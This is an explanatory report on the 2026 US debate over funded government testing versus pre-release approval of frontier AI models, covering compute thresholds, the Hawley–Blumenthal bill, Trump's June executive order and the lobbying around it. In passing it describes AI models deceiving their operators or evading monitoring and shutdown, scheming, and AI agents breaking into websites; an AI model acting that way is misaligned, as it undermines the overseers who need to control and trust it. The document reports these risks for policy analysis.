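# Pre-release approval versus funded government testing of frontier AI models in the 2026 US Congress

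## What testing and approval mean, and why Congress faced the choice in 2026

A government can test a product that may be dangerous and report what it finds, or it can forbid the product's sale until an official approves it. In 2026 the US Congress debated which approach to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In June, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, visited Washington and asked lawmakers to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any rule requiring companies to get federal approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Several of the bills before Congress took neither approach. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them.

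### Which models count

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a law needs a fixed threshold. Most proposals base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Compute is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which is a hundred million billion billion. California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, uses the same figure but applies only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The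 framework would also exempt small developers, because it would cover only those that meet both that threshold and a financial test of more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

A tenfold change in the compute threshold substantially changes how many models it covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. They did not include Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington a month earlier. Epoch AI works from estimates, so a regulator would need the developers' own figures to apply a compute rule.

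California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the main objection to such thresholds in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier state bill, S.B. 1047. He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. More efficient training could also produce models with frontier abilities that fall below any fixed threshold. The European Union addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

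President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, measured against a classified threshold, rather than by compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies. This definition tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered.

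### What a test before release looks for

Anthropic's framework names four risks that developers should test for, and most other proposals have a similar list.

- **Hacking.** Can the model find flaws in software and write working attacks on them?
- **Biological weapons.** Would it give a would-be attacker knowledge or practical help that is otherwise hard to get?
- **Loss of control.** Does it deceive the people who run it, or work around their attempts to monitor it or shut it down?
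- **Automated AI research.** Can it do the work of AI researchers, and so speed up the arrival of models that are more dangerous in the other three ways?

A model's risk depends only partly on its abilities. Developers normally release models with safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack, and these may make an otherwise alarming model tolerable. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint behind Altman's request, therefore calls for government testers to examine a model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remains. Testing the safeguards means trying to break them, as a determined criminal would.

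The tests measure how much help a particular model, with particular protections, gives with hacking. Someone has to decide how much help is too much before the result can count as a pass or a fail. A government that only tests can leave that decision to the developer, but one that approves releases has to decide for itself and needs a standard for doing so.

The science is uneven, too. Hacking is the easiest of the four to check, because an attack on software either works or fails. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs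 most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three have since fixed the flaws.

Nothing comparable exists for loss of control or automated research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, lists metrics for both among the things the plan depends on that nobody has built yet, and predicts that the work will take years. The lack of metrics is a problem for compulsory testing and a bigger one for approval, because an official who refused a release on either ground would have little evidence to cite.

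### How Mythos made release a government question

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and anyone with access could use it to look for more. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Carvao (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the limited release a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

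Anthropic acted voluntarily. No federal law required it to test Mythos for hacking ability or to hold the model back, and none would have stopped a competitor from releasing an equally capable model the same week. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to developers less interested in safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's hacking abilities within weeks, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

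The White House had spent the previous year opposing AI regulation. After Mythos, it briefly considered a government review before release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump signed in June made cooperation voluntary. Even so, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described a remarkable shift among officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks for months.

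The government could restrict access to AI models even without a law on releases. On June 12 it used export controls to cut off people who were not US citizens from Mythos and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, as CSIS recounts. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision, Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported. By August the advocacy group ARI was making a much broader charge, describing the administration in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants federal legislation and has a reason to put the point strongly, but the June directive alone shows that officials had some power to restrict models. So part of the question for Congress was whether to put such a power into law, with stated grounds and limits.

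### The range of government powers

Between leaving developers alone and licensing their products there are several steps. In order of strength:

| Power | What the developer must do | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary look | Nothing, though it may offer the government early access | Only the developer's own decision |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Submit the model to a government test | Only the developer's own decision, once the test is done |
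| Participation condition | Take part in a government testing programme | Failure to take part, whatever the tests show |
| Blocking power | Nothing in advance | A government order, on grounds set out in law |
| Pre-release approval | Ask for permission | The absence of a government yes |

Under the June executive order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. OpenAI's blueprint proposes mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, but without a veto. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the federal testing programme, but it sets no standard the model must meet. Anthropic's framework offers several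 versions of a power to block releases. On pre-release approval, CSIS notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, three years before Altman argued against it.

"Approve or test" leaves out the participation condition and the blocking power. A legislator who accepts Altman's main point, that no company should have to wait for an official's permission, can still want the government to be able to stop a model that government testers find dangerous, and neither option covers that view.

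Much of the practical difference between pre-release approval and a blocking power lies in what happens when the government is slow. Under pre-release approval, even a harmless model stays off the market until an overworked office approves it. Under a blocking power, the developer can release the model if the office doesn't act in time. OpenAI's blueprint expressly allows a developer to release without penalty if CAISI misses a deadline set by law.

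Opinion in Washington moved quickly towards the middle of the range. On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Six weeks later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had a bill ready that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were seeking a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

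### How a proposal becomes law, and how it gets money

An executive order takes effect when the president signs it, but it mainly directs federal agencies. A general requirement that private companies submit their models, or a ban on releasing them, normally takes an act of Congress. The process often starts with a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment. Representative Jay Obernolte released a 269-page AI draft in June and said in a statement, quoted by Roll Call, that he wanted to strengthen the text before formally introducing it. Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may rewrite it, send it to the full chamber or take no action. For a bill to become law, the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

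Most bills never leave committee. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, and it was still with the Senate Commerce Committee the following March, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a committee member, cosponsored it. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill a committee hearing, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

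Creating a programme and funding it are separate steps. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (2012) says that authorisation bills "establish, continue, or modify agencies or programs", while appropriations provide the money. An authorisation may name a sum as a ceiling and a recommendation, but *The Federal Budget*, a guide from the educators' association NAEYC, explains that this does not guarantee funding. Congress can also fund a programme it never authorised, because the requirement to authorise first comes from the two chambers' own rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains.

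Congress could therefore order AI testing without funding it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to open a testing programme but authorises no money for it. Congress could also give CAISI a larger budget for a year without making it permanent or giving it any power over developers. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for both a permanent legal footing and enough money to do the work. When Congress doesn't agree on a regular budget in time, it usually passes a stopgap that holds agencies near the previous year's level, which is a poor fit for a testing body that has to grow as fast as the models do.

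### One invented model

To compare the regimes, suppose that a hypothetical company with $5 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3×10^26 FLOP, and that testers have found that the model gives serious help with hacking.

The hypothetical model's training compute is three times the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and thirty times the one in Anthropic's framework, and its developer's revenue is ten times the threshold in California's law. Whether the model would be a "covered frontier model" under the executive order depends on the classified threshold, not on its training compute. When Anthropic announced Mythos, federal law would have allowed the hypothetical developer to read the testers' findings and release its model the same day.

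## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: no release without taking part in federal testing

The hypothetical developer would keep that freedom under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. But before release it would have to join a federal testing programme and give the Energy Department nearly anything it asked for about the model. The bill's text doesn't support some news reports' description of it as an approval bill, but it is vague enough in places that a slow or hostile department could make it work like one.

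### What the bill requires

The Senate bill has only five sections. It has no revenue test, so a university that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have the same duties as OpenAI. It defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce. The bill could therefore cover a company that heavily reworked another firm's open model.

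Each developer must participate in the Energy Department's new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and hand over, on request, the materials the program needs. These may include the model's code, training data, details of its design, and its weights (the numbers it learns in training). This goes well beyond filing a safety report, because anyone with the weights and code can run the model.

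Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying a covered system unless they are complying with those two duties. To "deploy" a system means to give anyone outside the developer's custody access to it, including through an open-source release. Use by the developer's own staff does not count. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to partner companies would have counted as deployment if the model had been above the threshold.

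A developer that breaks either duty, or deploys despite the bar, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. For the hypothetical company, the minimum is about 7 percent of its daily revenue. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine, what would justify more than the minimum, or how a developer could contest it.

The programme would "offer" standardised and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming (deceiving the people who built or run the system). It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which would be hard to measure by testing a single model. Some definitions are very loose. For example, a system loses control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction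 or programming", which is true of any software with a bug. Such loose definitions do little harm while the results are used only for a report, but they would be a poor basis for refusing a release.

Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. Where feasible, they would also arrange independent assessments by outside organisations. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks and safety measures. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes Blumenthal promising the public "the information necessary" to benefit from AI, but the bill does not require anyone to publish test results.

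The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, and update it every year. The plan must cover monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and any need for a new agency or more money. It must also recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements, although Congress could ignore the advice. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

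### Whether it is an approval bill

Nextgov used the word "approval" in its headline, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. According to the article, the bill would keep a model from consumers until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and the fine would apply for each day the model operated "without government clearance". The libertarian magazine Reason likewise described "testing and approval before deployment" in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*.

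Under Section 4(b), release depends only on whether the developer has cooperated with federal testing. The bill contains no safety criteria, such as a passing score or a result that would rule out a release, and it gives no official the job of clearing a model.

The hypothetical developer could join the programme, hand over the weights, learn from the testers that its model gives serious help with hacking, and release it anyway without violating the bill. A rival with a harmless model of the same size couldn't release it if the rival refused to give the department the model's training data. Because refusing is itself a violation, the rival would also owe at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the model. An approval law, such as Senator Adam Schiff's later MONITOR Act, would instead make release depend on a government decision about the model.

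Other accounts were more accurate. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report of the bill, said that developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, used the phrase "disclosure before deployment", which fits the text better than "approval". In *S 2938 Introduced*, Coyle (2025) pointed out that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but thought that a duty to provide information, backed by a heavy penalty, amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation.

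The sponsors also talked mostly about gathering information. Hawley called for "common-sense testing and oversight" so that Congress and the public could know more about the risks, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs to decide on regulation later.

### What happens if the testing is slow

The bill does not define "participate". The word could mean enrolling and answering the Secretary's requests, which would let a developer release a model while testing was still under way, or it could mean completing the tests. The first reading seems better, because the programme only has to "offer" tests and the ban on release does not mention completing them. But the department would interpret the word first, and a company facing an uncapped daily fine would probably wait until officials agreed that it had done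 enough, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from asking for permission.

The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and, unlike OpenAI's blueprint, has no clause letting a developer go ahead when the testers are late. Delay is likely, since the bill would give the department a compulsory programme to run but no new money for it. The Secretary can also keep requesting whatever information the programme needs, and each unanswered request could put the developer back out of compliance.

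This is the best case for Dean Ball's description of the bill, quoted in Reason, as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. No official could legally veto a model because it was dangerous, but an official who wanted to stop one could drag out the process. The developer would then have to choose between waiting, going to court and risking the fine.

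The bill also has timing problems at the start. Its duties have no start date of their own, so they would presumably apply from enactment, while the programme might not open for another 90 days. Developers couldn't take part until it opened, so the bar on release would either do nothing in the meantime or stop every release above the threshold. The bill makes no exception for models already on sale. Since "deploy" includes selling or providing access, a company that kept selling an old model above the threshold might be deploying it every day. These look like drafting oversights, and a committee could fix each in a sentence or two.

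### Why the Energy Department

The bill doesn't explain why the Energy Department would do the testing. The department runs the national laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances, all of which would be useful for classified tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. The laboratories have less obvious expertise in labour markets or civil liberties, where the bill also calls for risks to be examined. The bill doesn't mention CAISI. If Congress passed it and also gave CAISI the role that OpenAI proposes, developers could have to answer to two federal testers.

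Collecting the weights of the most capable American models in one department would also create an attractive target for spies. The bill makes the tests classified but sets no rules for how the department must store what developers hand over. Coyle noticed that the bill also wouldn't stop the department from sharing the material, either on its own initiative or in response to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets and classified records, so a competitor couldn't get a model just by requesting it, but a developer might still want the protection in the bill itself.

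### Supporters and critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the bill when it was introduced. In a statement that MacKenzie published for the group in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that if developers are right that AI may come to exceed human intelligence, Congress has to "get serious about federal oversight". Carson also welcomed the shift to oversight after a year in which Congress had mostly debated whether to do away with AI rules.

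MIRI's post, which gives its author's personal views, was more favourable still. The author liked the bill's attention to superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might escape their control. The bill would have the programme assess whether existing systems could reach that point and propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". In the author's view, the bill was a valuable foundation because it would build technical skill inside the government, keep Congress informed, set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development, and give the United States more credibility in negotiating limits with other countries.

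The same post notes that the bill doesn't require a plan to check on superintelligence projects abroad, or any disclosure before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. The second gap is serious for anyone worried about loss of control, because a model could do harm inside the company before release. That gap may be a little narrower than the post suggests. The bill's definition of a developer includes one "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to answer requests isn't limited to the weeks before a release, so the Secretary could perhaps ask about a model still in training. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which suggests that a model still in training isn't covered, and no developer would have to announce that a training run had begun.

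Reason objected that developers would spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping their tools" that they could otherwise spend on keeping the American lead in AI. Few companies would bear this burden, since few models exceed the threshold. It could still be substantial for them, because it depends less on the paperwork than on how long a release is delayed, and the bill sets no limit on the delay.

The bill tells the programme to develop "proposed options", including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law before the Energy Department could nationalise anything. The text therefore doesn't support Nicastro's (2026) claim in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* that if the department judged adverse events probable enough, "it would be allowed to nationalize the technology". Nicastro argued that fewer people would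 push the frontier forward if the government could take any company whose product was too good. An investor might reasonably dislike seeing nationalisation mentioned in a federal statute, even without the power to carry it out.

### From introduction to the call for a vote

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill about two months after the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that put innovation ahead of guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee is the only one of the committee's 28 members who has cosponsored it.

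Senator Marsha Blackburn had already adopted the idea for a much larger package before she signed on to S. 2938. A December 2025 summary of her AI framework from her office included an Energy Department programme with the same name and purpose, which was to collect data on adverse incidents. In March 2026, the same week she joined the bill, she released the framework as a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described a draft of nearly 300 pages that would place a duty of care on AI developers and end legal protections for websites that host what their users write. Blackburn offered the draft as the national law that Trump wanted in place of state rules. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that her framework would require certain developers to take part in evaluation programmes and submit advanced systems to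 the Energy Department.

The package gave the testing programme a second route through Congress but also many new opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the draft for, among other things, its treatment of copyright and its requirement that the Energy Department study nationalisation. A senator who wanted frontier models tested would have had to accept, or negotiate the removal of, many provisions unrelated to testing.

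In June 2026, Hawley brought up the original bill again in response to Trump's executive order. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), he supported the order's voluntary reviews but said "I would go farther." He wanted Congress to pass his and Blumenthal's bill, which "would make that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory". The bill's reporting and monitoring requirements are less than the government approval that the Humans First letter had called for in May. A week later, Hawley's *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) argued for binding rules on technology companies but did not propose that the government approve models. Its passage on safety was about chatbots and children, and in it he wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI "is your child's bedroom".

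It isn't clear whether Altman had this bill in mind when he asked lawmakers that month to reject pre-release approval. Neither he nor OpenAI is known to have mentioned S. 2938. Taken literally, his objection wouldn't apply to the bill, which doesn't require approval, and OpenAI accepts mandatory testing. But the company would still have reasons to dislike this version of testing, which could keep a model off the market while its developer and the Energy Department argued about access to training data.

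The sponsors made their strongest push in September, after AI agents had broken into public websites and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on the bill, saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what to do.

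By then some of the bill's supporters wanted more than it offered. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, and called this a minimum. S. 2938 would at most produce recommendations for such standards, nearly a year after becoming law. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a separate, forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

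## The campaign for government approval in May 2026 and the executive order that refused it

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. In May 2026 a senior White House official publicly raised the idea of such a requirement, and a group of President Trump's supporters campaigned for it. The executive order Trump signed on June 2 instead created a voluntary review and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Nearly all of its text was already in a draft he had declined to sign twelve days earlier.

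### "Just like an FDA drug"

On May 4, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on vetting new AI models. According to Hatheway's (2026) *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the order would set up a working group of officials and industry executives to find ways to give the government early access. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would run the review, which would not necessarily block a model's release. The next day, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

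On May 6, Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council went much further. He said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create security holes would be released to the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The equivalent for AI would be pre-release approval with the burden of proof on the developer.

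The White House began to retreat the same day. Susie Wiles, its chief of staff, wrote on X that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She also promised a strategy that "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Her statements did little to calm the industry. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* relayed a senior lobbyist's complaint to Politico that "there is no clarity" and that White House factions wanted different things.

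David Sacks, a venture capitalist, led the faction most opposed to approval. He had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He answered Hassett on Fox Business by saying that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, whatever American companies did. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, took this to mean that the government should harden American systems and leave American companies alone. If Sacks was right about the six months, a long approval process would waste time that defenders needed. But the same deadline is also a reason to give the government early access, because models like Mythos are good at finding the flaws that defenders have to fix.

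### The Humans First letter

Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI replacing people, sent Trump a letter on May 15, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Axios first reported the letter on May 18. More than 60 people signed it, around three dozen of them church leaders. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, and Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First.

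The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Bannon told Axios' *Scoop* that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval".

The signers distrusted the companies, which they described as racing to build ever more powerful systems with little accountability and unable to "police themselves". Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central passage, which cites as precedent the government's strict control of nuclear materials and rigorous certification of aviation systems. The signers concluded that frontier models deserve "the same seriousness and care" because they can now, or soon will be able to, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.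 Elsewhere in the letter, which Gizmodo also quoted, they listed risks to elections and the military.

Nuclear controls are the weaker precedent because they depend largely on materials that are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Aviation is closer, since a manufacturer needs a certificate before it can sell an airliner. But inspectors check aircraft against detailed standards that grew out of decades of accidents and engineering. An office approving AI models in 2026 would have had no comparable standards, least of all for loss of control, and would have had to write them while companies waited. A supporter of the letter could fairly reply that the first aircraft standards were crude too.

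The signers also asked the wrong branch of government for part of what they wanted. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* described the letter as a call for an executive order, but a general ban on releasing unapproved models would normally require an act of Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), also from May, addressed Congress's role more directly. It discussed review "before deployment is approved" and proposed relying on CAISI's expertise until Congress could create a dedicated agency.

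By the time the Humans First letter became public, approval had little support left in the White House. Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models.

### What Republican voters told pollsters

The campaigners could cite a poll as evidence that Republican voters supported them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, released the poll on May 22. Of the Republican voters polled, 79 percent favoured having the government test AI models before release to ensure that they are safe, and 87 percent favoured letting it block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* reports these figures but gives neither the number of people polled nor the exact wording of the questions.

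The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a stake in the answers. Its staff member Jason Van Beek had signed the Humans First letter, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for a mandatory review that would let the government block models posing an unacceptable national security risk (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

More people supported blocking than testing, which is odd because officials could hardly know which models to block without testing them. This is probably because the blocking question, as Kahn reports it, already describes the models as a threat. In a real case, the developer and the government would be arguing about whether the model was a threat. Neither result shows support for pre-release approval.

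Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) is better documented, though it too comes from a group that campaigns for oversight. It surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, with a margin of error of 4 points. Forty-seven percent strongly supported and 30 percent somewhat supported a plan Trump was considering to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before public release. Naming Trump in the question probably raised those numbers. The group also asked whether testing should be mandatory, which was closer to the choice facing the White House. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71 percent preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent thought companies should test voluntarily, and 12 percent wanted no testing before release.

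Wording can change such results by almost 20 points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters of all parties about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, which is roughly what the White House was offering. The Star-Telegram reported that 64 percent of Republicans in that June poll supported a "formal review process". A Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted on May 15–18 by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, found that 77 percent of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. The polls are good evidence that most Republican voters wanted some government check on AI, but weaker evidence about which check they wanted.

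### The signing that Trump called off

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. Legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

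*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks's intervention surprised officials. Kahn reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing.

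Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a later administration could make a voluntary review compulsory. He also feared that even a voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice.

The first of these points weakens the second. If companies were already giving CAISI early access, an order that put the arrangement in writing should not have delayed them much. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it would mostly have added coordination to the existing agreements. Still, they accepted that a 90-day review, the maximum in the draft, was a real drawback, because companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noticed that developers released six models in three months.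 At that rate, reviewers could quickly have fallen behind. Some in the industry wanted a 14-day limit, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

Companies also had narrower complaints. An industry source asked Axios whether giving the US government a model for up to 90 days would prevent a developer from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The source also questioned why the Treasury, which has little expertise in software security, had a leading role in finding and fixing flaws. The Treasury probably got that role because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had led much of the administration's response to Mythos.

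Sacks's worry about licensing in practice is harder to dismiss, because a disclaimer in the text cannot settle how officials might use an informal arrangement. But officials did not need an order to put pressure on a developer. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which Kahn called "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that cancelling the order would only preserve what Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had described as an "opaque and essentially lawless" system, in which officials settle each case privately. They thought the cybersecurity threats from frontier models were serious enough to justify the draft's drawbacks, but admitted that a secret NSA benchmark and a government role in choosing early users could let officials favour some companies over others.

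The industry was split over the voluntary review. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing companies, lobbied against it.

### Whether the draft's 90 days were mandatory

News reports disagreed about what Trump had turned down. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models, but SiliconANGLE (2026) described a voluntary programme in which review would start "at least 90 days" before release. When Trump signed the final order, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said the cancelled version had "stricter requirements".

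Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full the draft that leaked after the cancelled ceremony. The draft told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for "up to 90 days", so 90 days was a maximum. Its clause disclaiming licensing had the same wording as the one in the signed order. An earlier version may have been tougher, since Görgen mentions that officials had rewritten the text to rule out mandatory licensing.

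BGR found only two notable differences between that draft and the order Trump signed. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. Axios's sources said Sacks had shortened the period, kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. They also said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause on licensing. Of these provisions, only the shorter period was new after May 21. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

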